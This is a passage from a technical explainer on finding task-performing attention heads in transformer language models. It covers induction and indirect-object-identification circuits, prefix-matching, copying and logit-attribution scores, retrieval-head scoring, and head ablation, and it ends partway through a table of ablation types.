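# Finding the attention heads that carry out a task, and what toy simulations can and cannot show about them

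## Attention heads, circuits and what it means for a head to carry out a task

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its attention heads are small units that each read information from earlier positions in the text and add it to the current position. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still study, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) displays more than 36,000 heads from 37 models, an average of nearly a thousand per model.

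Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into steps a person can follow. Researchers in this field routinely look for the heads that carry out a given task, such as continuing a repeated phrase or picking the right name. They shortlist candidate heads, remove them, swap their outputs between prompts, search for groups that work together, and run controls. A head can carry out a task in several senses, and some are much harder to establish than others.

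### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

A language model operates on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, often of around 50,000 entries. A common word is usually one token, while longer words and numbers break into several. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and 1776 into "1" and "776". Experimenters therefore tend to pick names and answers that are single tokens, so that one number can represent how strongly the model favors an answer.

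That number is the logit, the score the model gives each token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The difference between two tokens' logits is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A difference of 0 means the two tokens are equally likely, and a difference of 3.56 means one is about 35 times as likely as the other.

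The residual stream runs from the token embeddings to the logits. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each position in the text has its own vector, which starts as the token's embedding, a list of learned numbers that represents the token. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back. A later layer can't overwrite what an earlier one added, but it can cancel it by adding the negative. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers so far. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U converts the vector into logits. MLP layers process each position separately, so only attention heads move information between positions.

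The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head typically works with 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore write into the same stream without affecting each other. A head in layer 2 can also write something that no other component reads until layer 9.

### One head as a formula

Write x_j for the residual stream vector at position j. The head first computes a value vector for each position, W_V x_j. At the current position i it then takes a weighted average of those values over the positions up to and including i. The weights A_ij, which are the head's attention pattern, are positive and sum to 1. Finally it multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream:

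output of head h at position i = W_O^h · Σ_j A_ij · W_V x_j

The usual textbook formula, also given in Kadem and Zheng's *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), stacks the averages from all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large matrix W_O. Elhage and colleagues split W_O into one block per head, W_O^h, which turns the product into a sum with one term per head. Here, "the output of a head" means that head's term, with W_O^h already applied. The vector one step earlier has 64 or so numbers in coordinates specific to that head, so an analyst who records it can't compare it with the residual stream or the vocabulary.

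The attention weights come from two further matrices. The current position supplies a query, W_Q x_i, each candidate position supplies a key, W_K x_j, and their dot product is the score:

score_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d, where d is the length of the key vector

A softmax over the candidate positions turns the scores into the weights A_ij. Layer normalisation (which rescales the vector before each layer uses it) and position encodings complicate these formulas but don't change their basic form.

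The four matrices affect the head's output only through two products. The product of W_Q and W_K, called the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The product of W_O and W_V, called the OV circuit, determines what the head writes once it attends somewhere. In a single-layer model, multiplying the OV circuit by the embedding and unembedding gives a table of how attention to any token changes the logit of each possible output token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this table has 2.5 billion entries, which is one reason people run experiments on heads instead of reading their weights.

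Elhage and colleagues found that, because of this division into two halves, a head in a one-layer model that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", but what it writes depends only on "keep", so it raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" after either word.

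A QK score affects attention only relative to the scores at other positions, because the softmax normalizes them together. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break a score down into contributions from particular pieces of information at the two positions, but they note that this leaves open why the head did not attend to another position.

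### Two heads that work together

Researchers also use "circuit" for something larger than half a head. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, treat the model as a graph whose nodes are its components and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. They count a head separately at each token position, since a head may matter only at the last word of a sentence.

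The smallest circuit that researchers understand well is the one behind induction. After a sequence of the form A B … A, an induction head attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next. It needs a partner in an earlier layer, a previous-token head. Take the four tokens "fox lamp rain fox", after which "lamp" would continue the pattern:

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds there | Does it match the query "fox"? |
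|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fox | nothing useful | no |
| 2 | lamp | "the token before this is fox" | yes |
| 3 | rain | "the token before this is lamp" | no |
| 4 | fox | "the token before this is rain" | no |

In the first layer, the previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it, and its OV circuit copies the identity of the token there into a part of the residual stream that the current token's own embedding leaves free. In the second layer, the induction head at position 4 forms a query from the current token, "fox". Its keys come from the marks in the third column, so the query matches position 2, whose mark records the "fox" before it, rather than position 1, where "fox" stands. The OV circuit then reads the token at position 2, "lamp", and writes a vector that raises the logit of "lamp". When nothing matches, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied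 attend to the first token of the text and have almost no effect.

Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the output of one head enters the keys of another. A head's output can also enter another head's queries or values. A single layer cannot run the procedure because its heads have access to "fox" at position 4 and "lamp" at position 2, but nothing at position 2 records that "fox" came before "lamp".

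The table shows the minimal version. After publication, Elhage and colleagues found a bug in the software that had measured which heads feed into which. The corrected measurement showed that two of the induction heads in their two-layer model also draw on a head that attends to several recent tokens, though the previous-token head remained central.

Such tracing is far harder in a model with many layers and MLPs, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by what they do on a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact copy of itself. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one (a prefix-matching score measures how strongly), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to. Using random tokens rules out simpler heads that attend to any earlier word that would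 plausibly come next. Olsson and colleagues add that real heads have both properties to varying degrees. The definition doesn't specify the mechanism, so a head can qualify before anyone has found the previous-token head that feeds it.

### Four claims about one head

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue it with "Mary". Researchers usually score the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

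Wang and colleagues introduced the task and measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, which gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. The most likely reason for the gap is that the first measure compares only the two names and ignores any other word the model might have ranked first.

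Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads for this task in GPT-2 small. The circuit includes heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, counting from zero), which they called name mover heads. The case for that name contains four different claims.

It is easiest to check whether the head attends in a pattern that suits the task. At the end of the sentence, the name movers put an average attention of 0.59 on "Mary". This is weak evidence by itself. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names in the same way but write in the opposite direction, which makes the right answer less likely. Kadem and Zheng review older experiments in which researchers drastically altered attention patterns without changing the predictions. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports a similar gap in small models trained on bracket sequences. Hierarchical attention in some heads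 was a good predictor that a model would follow the correct nesting rule, but it did not cause that behaviour, since blocking the pattern could strengthen the rule.

The token a head attends to can also be misleading. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had written information about Zambia at that "a". When they replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia in the text, the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The head was responding to a mismatch between countries, which could not be seen from the two words alone.

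Another claim is that the head's output carries information about the task. Wang and colleagues projected the name movers' outputs onto the directions of the two names in the vocabulary and found that the more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction (a correlation above 0.81). Where the information is less direct, researchers fit a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from the activations. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) used probes in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. From five selected heads at a time, the probes identified the kind of problem in the prompt (arithmetic, dates, clock times and so on) with an accuracy between 0.76 and 0.93. A probe shows that information can be read from the activations, but later layers may not use it.

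Testing whether a head affects behaviour requires intervening on it. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell sharply for the three name movers and rose for heads 10.7 and 11.10. This is causal evidence, which attention patterns and probes do not provide. However, it does not show what a head contributes, since a head may be necessary because it maintains something that the rest of the model needs on almost any prompt.

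The hardest claim to establish is that the head performs a specific step, in this case copying the name it attends to. Wang and colleagues tested this using the head's weights. They passed the residual stream at a name through the head's OV circuit and the unembedding, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest logits. It was in more than 95% of samples for each name mover, against less than 20% for an average head. They also found that a group of earlier heads changes the name movers' queries so that they avoid attending to the repeated name. The description of the head now covers its input, operation and output, with separate evidence for each.

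In one case from Quirke's study, the evidence looks almost as good but the named step fails. The task was adding and subtracting clock times, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 (a factor of about 6.5), compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of problem. Information about the task could be read from the heads, and restoring the leading head's original output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. One might conclude from these results that this head stores the instruction "add".

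To test that, Quirke copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a matched subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but copying the output from a prompt with the same operation as the target raised it by 1.338. The increase came from general context that the head carried between prompts, not from the operation.

This result is limited because Quirke ran the transfer test with full controls in only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and problem type. The same general method did recover a known task vector in Qwen when the prompt left the task open, raising success from 0.267 to 0.800, but there is no evidence that it would detect an instruction held by attention heads when the prompt explicitly asks for something else. Quirke therefore does not conclude that such a state is absent. Transfer also tests for only one kind of role. An induction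 head performs a step that can be described clearly, yet its output on a given prompt is that prompt's B. Copying that output elsewhere would transfer the answer but not the procedure, which is in the weights.

### Four settings in which researchers study heads

Evidence for the same claim can come from very different systems, and a result in one does not by itself show that the claim holds in another.

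In simulated attention, a person writes the attention pattern by formula or by hand, without using a model. *Attention head fingerprints*, a teaching page, displays twelve such patterns over a short text about a cat, with a note that they are synthetic. A simulated pattern can illustrate induction or test whether a detection score responds as it should. But it has no values or logits behind it, so it produces no behaviour that anyone could change.

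A toy model is a small transformer that researchers train or construct for an artificial task. They can make any intervention on it and often know the right answer, but the result may depend on the particular training run. Quirke trained a two-layer, four-head transformer three times, from different random starting points, on addition and subtraction modulo 10. All three copies learned the task perfectly, but only one formed a strong, compact internal state for the operation. In that copy, moving the state switched the answer in 94% of cases. The two-layer models of Elhage and colleagues are a borderline case because they learned from real text, including fragments of LaTeX and HTML, but had no MLP layers, which hold two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer.

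Researchers can also give a trained language model artificial input. *Induction Mosaic* maps the induction heads of about 40 open-source models by measuring their attention on repeated random tokens. The weights are real, but the input is unlike anything in the models' training data. IOI prompts are somewhat closer to normal use because they are grammatical English, though Wang and colleagues generated all of them from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

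It is hardest to say what a head does on ordinary text, where it may do several things. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line. On a broad sample of text, it also connected the two halves of split words and the two tokens of a year, though it attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither its attention patterns nor breakdowns of its attention scores on individual examples had revealed this limit. Kamath and colleagues label heads by their role on the prompt under study and generally do not expect them to play only that role elsewhere. Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence on induction heads as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but mostly correlational for large ones.

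## Shortlisting heads from attention patterns and outputs

Testing whether a head affects behaviour takes at least one extra run of the model per prompt, so testing every head in a model with a thousand heads takes at least a thousand extra runs per prompt. Researchers therefore usually begin with scores that they can compute for every head from one ordinary run. Some scores measure where a head attends, and others measure what it writes. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, estimate that swapping each head's output in turn takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as their own score. Because these scores are computed without changing anything in the model, a high score only makes a head a candidate for further tests.

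### Prefix matching on repeated random tokens

The prefix-matching score for induction heads is the most widely used of these. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) give a recent version in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They draw T = 50 random tokens, append a copy, run the model on the resulting 100 tokens and record every head's attention pattern.

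If positions count from 0, the first copy fills positions 0 to T − 1 and the second fills T to 2T − 1. The token at position i in the second copy also stands at i − T, and the token that followed it there stands at i − T + 1. That is where an induction head should attend, so the score is the average attention to that position:

prefix-matching score = 1/(T − 1) · Σ A_{i, i−T+1}, summed over i from T to 2T − 2

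The sum leaves out the last position of the second copy, where the input has no next token to predict. With T = 4 and the tokens "fox lamp rain door fox lamp rain door", three positions remain:

| Position i | Current token | Where an induction head should attend | Attention paid there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | fox | position 1, lamp | 0.8 |
| 5 | lamp | position 2, rain | 0.7 |
| 6 | rain | position 3, door | 0.9 |

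This head scores (0.8 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.8.

To turn scores into a list of heads, Li and colleagues sort them from highest to lowest and work out three counts. K_elbow is the rank at which the sorted curve bends most (the point farthest from a straight line joining its two ends, searched within the top 20% of ranks). K_0.1 and K_0.3 are the numbers of heads that score above 0.1 and above 0.3. They keep the top K heads, where

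K = max( min(K_elbow, K_0.1), K_0.3 )

Li and colleagues cut the list of heads at the bend in the curve, but they drop any head that doesn't exceed 0.1 and keep every head above 0.3, even past the bend. If the curve bends at rank 12 while 9 heads exceed 0.1 and 4 exceed 0.3, the rule keeps 9. With the same heads and a bend at rank 3, it keeps 4. In GPT-2 small, they count 24 to 26 induction heads, depending on the task they had trained it on further.

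Other papers select heads differently. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) averages the score over 40 sequences and takes the top k heads, without a threshold. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or higher, with some up to 0.98. Any cutoff is partly a convention, because the scores form a continuum. Olsson and colleagues found that the split between high and low scorers is less sharp in full-size models than in small ones.

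Olsson and colleagues used random tokens to exclude heads that merely follow word associations, for example by attending from "olive" to an earlier "oil". *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) gives a similar reason for using random tokens.

When building random sequences, Olsson and colleagues leave out the most and least common tokens, and Li and colleagues skip the first hundred vocabulary entries, which include special and reserved tokens. Induction heads often attend to the first token when nothing matches, and Olsson and colleagues warn that without a start-of-sequence token, some heads that do prefix matching on real text score anomalously low on random sequences. The 100-token input that Li and colleagues describe has no start token.

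### How sequence length and a fixed gap distort the score

Consider a head that spreads its attention evenly over everything it can attend to. At position i it puts 1/(i + 1) on each position, including the one that counts. With T = 4, its score is the average of 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7, or about 0.17. With longer sequences, the same head scores much lower:

| T | Score of a head that attends evenly |
|---|---|
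| 4 | 0.170 |
| 7 | 0.098 |
| 25 | 0.028 |
| 50 | 0.014 |

For large T, the even-attention score approaches 0.69/T. A threshold of 0.1 is therefore about seven times that score at T = 50, but below it at T = 4. Suppose someone applies the rule above to a toy model whose eight heads all attend evenly. At T = 4, all eight score above 0.1 and none above 0.3, so the number counted as induction heads depends on where that person places the elbow, although the curve is flat and has no elbow. At T = 50, the rule would correctly keep none. Anyone who has to use short sequences, as researchers often do with toy models, should compute the even-attention score for that length and set the threshold well above it.

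A second problem, which longer sequences don't fix, is that the correct position in the standard protocol is always T − 1 places back. At T = 50, a head that always attends 49 places back, whatever the tokens are, therefore scores a perfect 1.0 without matching any tokens. Averaging over more random sequences doesn't help, because they all have the same gap.

Changing the gap reveals such a head. If T goes from 50 to 60, the correct position moves to 59 places back, so the positional head's score falls from 1 to 0, while a real induction head should score about the same. Inserting a varying number of unrelated tokens between the two copies works equally well. Another test is to run 2T random tokens with no repeats. An induction head then has nothing to match, but the positional head still attends 49 places back.

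A trained language model is unlikely to contain a head that always attends exactly 49 places back. Short sequences are riskier because many heads attend to nearby tokens. At T = 2, the correct position is one place back, so an ordinary previous-token head gets a perfect score. A head that attends equally to the current token and the four before it scores 0.2 at T = 4 and 0 at T = 50. The risk also applies to a toy model trained only on sequences with one fixed period, since attending a fixed distance back then fully solves the task. Planting heads with known patterns can show whether a protocol catches such cases.

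### Published scores with the same name differ

Olsson and colleagues repeat a sequence of 25 random tokens so that it occurs four times. A token in the fourth copy then has three earlier matches, and a head may divide its attention among them. They describe their score as the average of all the attention values to earlier matches. Taken literally, that gives even a perfect head no more than 0.5, because each token's attention sums to 1 and tokens in the last three copies have two earlier matches on average. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* also uses four copies, of 50 tokens each, but reports scores up to 0.98. Its score must therefore add up each token's attention to all earlier matches before averaging over tokens. A threshold of 0.3 is much stricter if the attention values are averaged individually than if they are added up first.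 The extra copies also don't solve the problem of the fixed gap, since a head that always attends T − 1 places back attends to a correct position in every copy after the first.

The definition of the prefix-matching score can also be off by one position. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) defines it as attention from the second A back to the first A, instead of to the B after it. Under that definition, a perfect induction head scores 0 and a head that only finds earlier copies of the current token scores 1. This may be a slip in the description and not in the measurement. Such a slip is easy to make from the wording of Olsson and colleagues. Even after they corrected it in September 2022, it refers to earlier tokens "that were followed by the current and/or recent tokens", which would be the token before A, although their next sentence makes clear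 that they mean the token that induction predicts. The index in the formula or the code is worth checking before comparing two sets of scores.

### The copying score

Prefix matching concerns only the QK half of a head, so Olsson and colleagues also compute a copying score, which measures whether a head raises the logit of the token it attends to.

They run the model on 25 random tokens and multiply the head's output by the unembedding matrix to get the head's direct effect on every logit. They subtract the mean effect, since adding the same amount to all logits doesn't change the probabilities, and set negative values to zero so that only increases count. The score is the attended token's share of the total increase across all tokens in the sample, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Because decreases count as zero, a head can get the lowest score if it suppresses the attended token or if it has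 no effect on that token's logit and raises others.

Another version needs no input at all. It starts from the table that shows how attention to each token changes each logit, which follows from the OV circuit. An eigenvector of this table is a mixture of tokens that comes out as the same mixture multiplied by a number, the eigenvalue. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to the mixture raises the logits of the same tokens, which is copying. The score is

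copying score = (sum of the eigenvalues) / (sum of their absolute values)

For example, if the eigenvalues are 3, 2 and −1, the score is 4/6, or about 0.67. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* uses a score of this kind, where 1 is ideal. Olsson and colleagues found that, in small attention-only models, such scores correlate well with the copying score measured on random tokens.

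Researchers disagree about whether shortlisting induction heads requires both a prefix-matching score and a copying score. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* uses prefix matching alone because less relevant heads also tend to copy strongly. That is a good reason not to rely on copying scores alone, but a weaker reason to leave them out. Olsson and colleagues found that heads with high prefix-matching scores usually copy, so using prefix matching alone will often give a similar list. But it can't rule out heads that suppress the token they attend to. Wang and colleagues found that the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, which attend to names but lower their logits, also lower the logit of the correct next token on repeated random sequences.

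Both scores also measure copying one token at a time. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy tokens from heads that copy concepts, whose names may take several tokens. The token copiers tend to attend to the next token, as the standard score requires. The concept copiers tend to attend to the last token of the concept, although Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b each have a few heads that seem to do both. A sequence of random tokens contains hardly any multi-token words, so the standard score would probably miss a head that copies only concepts.

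### Direct logit attribution

The copying score asks whether a head promotes whatever it attends to. Most tasks have a particular right answer, and direct logit attribution measures how much each head promotes that answer over a wrong one. Because the final residual stream is a sum, the logit difference splits into one term per component, apart from normalisation. For a head h in the IOI task, with its choice between "Mary" and "John", the term is

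direct contribution of h = (output of h at the last position) · (u_Mary − u_John)

Here u_Mary and u_John are the rows of the unembedding matrix for the two names. Suppose the stream had only three dimensions, with a head output of (2, −1, 0.5), u_Mary = (1, 0, 2) and u_John = (0, 1, 1). Then u_Mary − u_John = (1, −1, 1), and the head contributes 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 in favour of "Mary". A head that raised both names equally would contribute 0.

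The head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so its term can be split further by position. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this to attribute a logit to each head and each source position. An analyst can then check whether a head's contribution in favour of "Mary" comes from the position of "Mary" or from somewhere else.

#### Normalisation

Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. That size depends on all the components, so the terms don't add up exactly to the logits. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* ignores the division. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) fixes the divisor at the value it had in the actual run, which makes each contribution linear. If the divisor was 10, the 3.5 above becomes 0.35. *The Hydra Effect* also subtracts the mean logit over the vocabulary, which affects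 the score of a single token but cancels in a difference between two tokens.

Ignoring the divisor doesn't change the ranking of heads at one position, because they all share it. But it does affect averages over many prompts because, as Gema and colleagues point out, the divisor changes from step to step, so some steps count for more than they should. Holding the divisor fixed avoids this, but still assumes that it would stay the same if the head were removed.

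The error seems modest in practice. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), a study of how GPT-2 small picks a plausible end year for an event, compares projections onto the vocabulary with an intervention that includes the normalisation. The results were largely similar and differed mainly in magnitude.

#### Effects that pass through other components

A larger problem is that direct logit attribution counts only a head's direct effect on the logits. The previous-token head in an induction circuit can score close to zero because its output affects the logits through the induction head's keys. The same applies to the heads in the IOI circuit that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The method can therefore miss heads at the beginning of a circuit even when it finds those at the end.

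*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studies how Chinchilla, a large language model from DeepMind, answers multiple-choice questions with options A to D. It identifies 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) whose direct effects account for almost all of the model's performance. But for at least one of them, most of the total effect ran through later heads that write the correct letter. An indirect effect can also cancel a direct one, so a component with a large attribution can have no net effect on the answer, or even the opposite effect.

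A high attribution can also be spurious. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a head in the first layer of GELU-4L, a four-layer model, whose output later components erase. Its authors picked four tokens, including "bottom" and "Church", whose unembedding vectors happen to align with the head's output. They then built prompts for which the model predicts those tokens, such as "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". Direct logit attribution credited the head with favoring "bottom" over "top". Replacing the head's input with unrelated text did not change its attributed contribution, so that contribution can't have depended on anything in the prompt. The components that erase the head's output receive a matching negative attribution, which a ranking by positive contributions alone would omit.

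### Scoring what retrieval heads write

Retrieval heads find information stated earlier in a long text. Researchers usually look for them with needle-in-a-haystack prompts, which contain a short statement (the needle) within a long stretch of irrelevant text, followed by a question about the statement. An established score gives a head credit when the token it attends to most is in the needle and is the same as the token the model generates.

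The token-matching rule works only if the needle contains the answer exactly as the model gives it and the head attends to that token. Gema and colleagues use a benchmark called NoLiMa, whose questions share few or no words with the needle. A head may help the model answer "Yuki" by attending to "Eiffel Tower" in a statement about Yuki and writing in the direction of the name. The rule gives this head no credit because it did not attend to "Yuki". The best head's average score was 0.97 on literal prompts and 0.03 on NoLiMa, and they attribute the drop to the scoring rule rather than to a change in what the heads do.

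Their alternative, logit-contribution scoring (LOCOS), applies direct logit attribution to each source position. For a head that attends from position i to position j, the contribution to the answer token is

φ_j = A_ij · (u_answer · W_O^h W_V x_j)

The score compares the needle, which has n tokens, with the rest of a context of N tokens:

score = (sum of φ_j inside the needle) − n/(N − n) · (sum of φ_j outside it)

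In the worked example from Gema and colleagues, a 12-token needle is in a context of 3,000 tokens. The head contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki" from the needle and 58.3 from everywhere else. The 58.3 scales down to 0.23 for a stretch of 12 tokens, and subtracting that from 4.7 gives a score of about 4.5. The subtraction removes contributions that are unrelated to the needle, such as a general preference for a common token. Gema and colleagues then average the score over all answer tokens in the prompts that the model answered correctly.

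To test the ranking, they disabled the top heads by replacing each head's query with its average, which makes attention nearly independent of the text. They measured the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1. Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, started at 0.401:

| How the heads were ranked | ROUGE-L with 5 heads disabled | With 50 heads disabled |
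|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Token matching on literal prompts | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Token matching on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Disabling random heads left the result between 0.358 and 0.402. Disabling fifty LOCOS heads was enough to destroy the behaviour, while disabling fifty heads from the older ranking reduced it by about a quarter.

Part of that gain comes from comparing the needle with its surroundings. Gema and colleagues also tried a score that makes the same comparison but uses plain attention in place of φ. Disabling its top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B lowered ROUGE-L to 0.148, so the comparison accounted for roughly half of the improvement over token matching. The two scores did about equally well in two of the six models tested. In Gemma-3-27B, attention alone did better at some depths. With 20 heads disabled, for example, ROUGE-L fell to 0.118, against 0.369 for LOCOS. But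 including the output gave more reliable results across models, and disabling the heads LOCOS selected caused a severe or total collapse in all six.

The test looks somewhat circular, since it selects heads that push towards the answer and then shows that removing them hurts the answer. Gema and colleagues respond by pointing to the heads at the bottom of the ranking, which also contribute heavily to the answer's logit, but mostly from outside the needle. Disabling 50 of them left performance near the baseline. This only partly answers the objection, because by their own derivation a head that writes against the answer from inside the needle also gets a negative score, and we wouldn't expect removing it to hurt performance. Other tasks provide better evidence. Disabling the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B cut accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several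 paragraphs, while recall of well-known facts and simple arithmetic stayed near normal. However, across six models and two such long-text benchmarks, LOCOS heads were the most damaging to remove in only 6 of 12 cases.

Like direct logit attribution, LOCOS doesn't account for what later layers do with a head's output. Later heads may amplify or cancel it, and a later MLP may turn an output that seems irrelevant into the answer. Gema and colleagues compared the ten heads LOCOS scored highest with the ten that mattered most when they swapped outputs one head at a time. The two lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. In Gemma-3-12B, LOCOS also picked several first-layer heads that the swaps did not flag. The data don't show whether these are artefacts of the projection or whether other heads compensate when only one is changed.

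### Induction heads by behaviour and by mechanism

"Induction head" has two definitions. Elhage and colleagues defined the term by the two-head mechanism, and Olsson and colleagues defined it by behaviour on repeated random tokens. The scores above establish only that a head meets the second definition, which is easy to apply to any model whose attention patterns are available. In a comment published with the Olsson paper, Tom Lieberum used it to find candidates in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, including head 20 in layer 21 of GPT-2 XL.

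Olsson and colleagues tried to connect the behavioural test to the mechanism. For each head, they combined the weight matrices through which earlier heads that attend to the previous token could feed its keys, and measured how strongly the result favours a match between identical tokens. In small models, this measure correlated well with the prefix-matching score. This supports using the test as a stand-in for the mechanism in such models, but it doesn't show that a high-scoring head in the middle of a large model works the same way.

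The simple mechanism is incomplete even in two-layer models. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a replication alongside the same paper. Removing a head damages the model's performance, and he measured how much of that damage he could avoid by keeping the head but replacing its attention with an idealised pattern. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token avoided 99% of the damage. For the induction head, attending to exact one-token matches, or to the first token if there were none, avoided only about 65%. Including matches of two tokens in a row added another 10 percentage points, which leaves about a quarter unexplained. Heads can also produce the same behaviour in other ways, such as finding the earlier occurrence and then using position information to move one place forward.

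The behavioural definition has the opposite problem, since it can give heads with different jobs the same name. In GPT-2 small, heads 5.5 and 6.9 are the induction heads of the IOI circuit, and Wang and colleagues confirmed that both are among the five heads with the highest induction scores. The name movers 9.6 and 9.9 also rank in the top tenth of the model's heads for both prefix matching and copying, so all four heads meet the behavioural definition. But on an IOI prompt, 5.5 and 6.9 help to detect that a name has occurred twice, other heads pass this information on, and the name movers then copy the remaining name.

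One explanation is that random tokens remove every cue except repetition, so a head that normally uses grammar or meaning to decide what to copy may rely on repetition instead. A high score would then show that the head can do induction, but would give little information about how often it does so on real text. A defender of the behavioural definition can answer that it was never meant to be a full description, and Olsson and colleagues themselves found that some of their induction heads also take part in more abstract tasks, such as translation. The disagreement matters most when someone uses the two-head mechanism to explain a head identified by its score, because the score gives no direct evidence for that mechanism. Some researchers avoid random tokens. Luger and colleagues, for example, compute induction scores on ordinary text.

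Li and colleagues provide some data on how often high-scoring heads matter for other tasks. They compared their induction heads with the heads that a gradient-based estimate ranks as important for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. The highest value, for GPT-2 small on a conversational question-answering dataset, is only 16.66%. This percentage is hard to interpret because the lists have very different lengths, 24 and 109 heads. It implies that 19 of the 24 induction heads were on the list of important heads, but about 18 would be there by chance, because that list contains three quarters of the model's 144 heads. For sentiment in film reviews, the same calculation gives 2 of 24, where chance would give about 13.

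## Removing a head: zero, mean and resample ablation

Researchers test whether the model needs a shortlisted head by removing it and measuring what changes, a procedure called ablation. Removing a head means replacing its output with something else, even if that is zero, because later layers still read the residual stream. The choice of replacement can change which heads look important.

### The procedure

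1. Choose a set of prompts and a metric, such as the logit difference in the IOI task.
2. Run the intact model on the prompts and record the metric as the baseline.
3. Run the model again and replace the output of one head.
4. Let the later layers compute from the altered residual stream, and record the metric again.
5. Subtract the baseline, restore the head and repeat with the next one.

If removing a head lowered GPT-2 small's logit difference on IOI prompts from 3.56 to 2.56, the head's effect would be −1, and the odds of the right name against the wrong one would fall by a factor of about 2.7.

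Because the later layers recompute their outputs after an ablation, the measured effect includes the effects a head has through other heads, which direct logit attribution misses. It also includes any compensation by later heads, so a small effect doesn't prove that the head was doing nothing.

The metric has to be measured downstream of the head. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) measures a shift in activations three quarters of the way through the model, because heads above the middle layer can't affect activations at the middle layer. The metric can score either the task itself or the distance from the intact model's predictions. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, prefer the distance. It is zero for the intact model and can only go up, so a head whose removal improves the answers looks just as important as one whose removal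 damages them, whereas a logit difference rises in the first case and falls in the second.

Researchers often make the replacement just before the output matrix. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), for example, replaces a head's slice of the activations with its average at that point. Since the matrix only multiplies the slice, this has the same effect as replacing the head's final output with its average.

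### What to put in the head's place

Write a(x) for the head's output on prompt x, and x′ for a prompt from a reference set. The three standard types of ablation are:

| Type | Replacement for a(x) | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | the effect of the head writing nothing |
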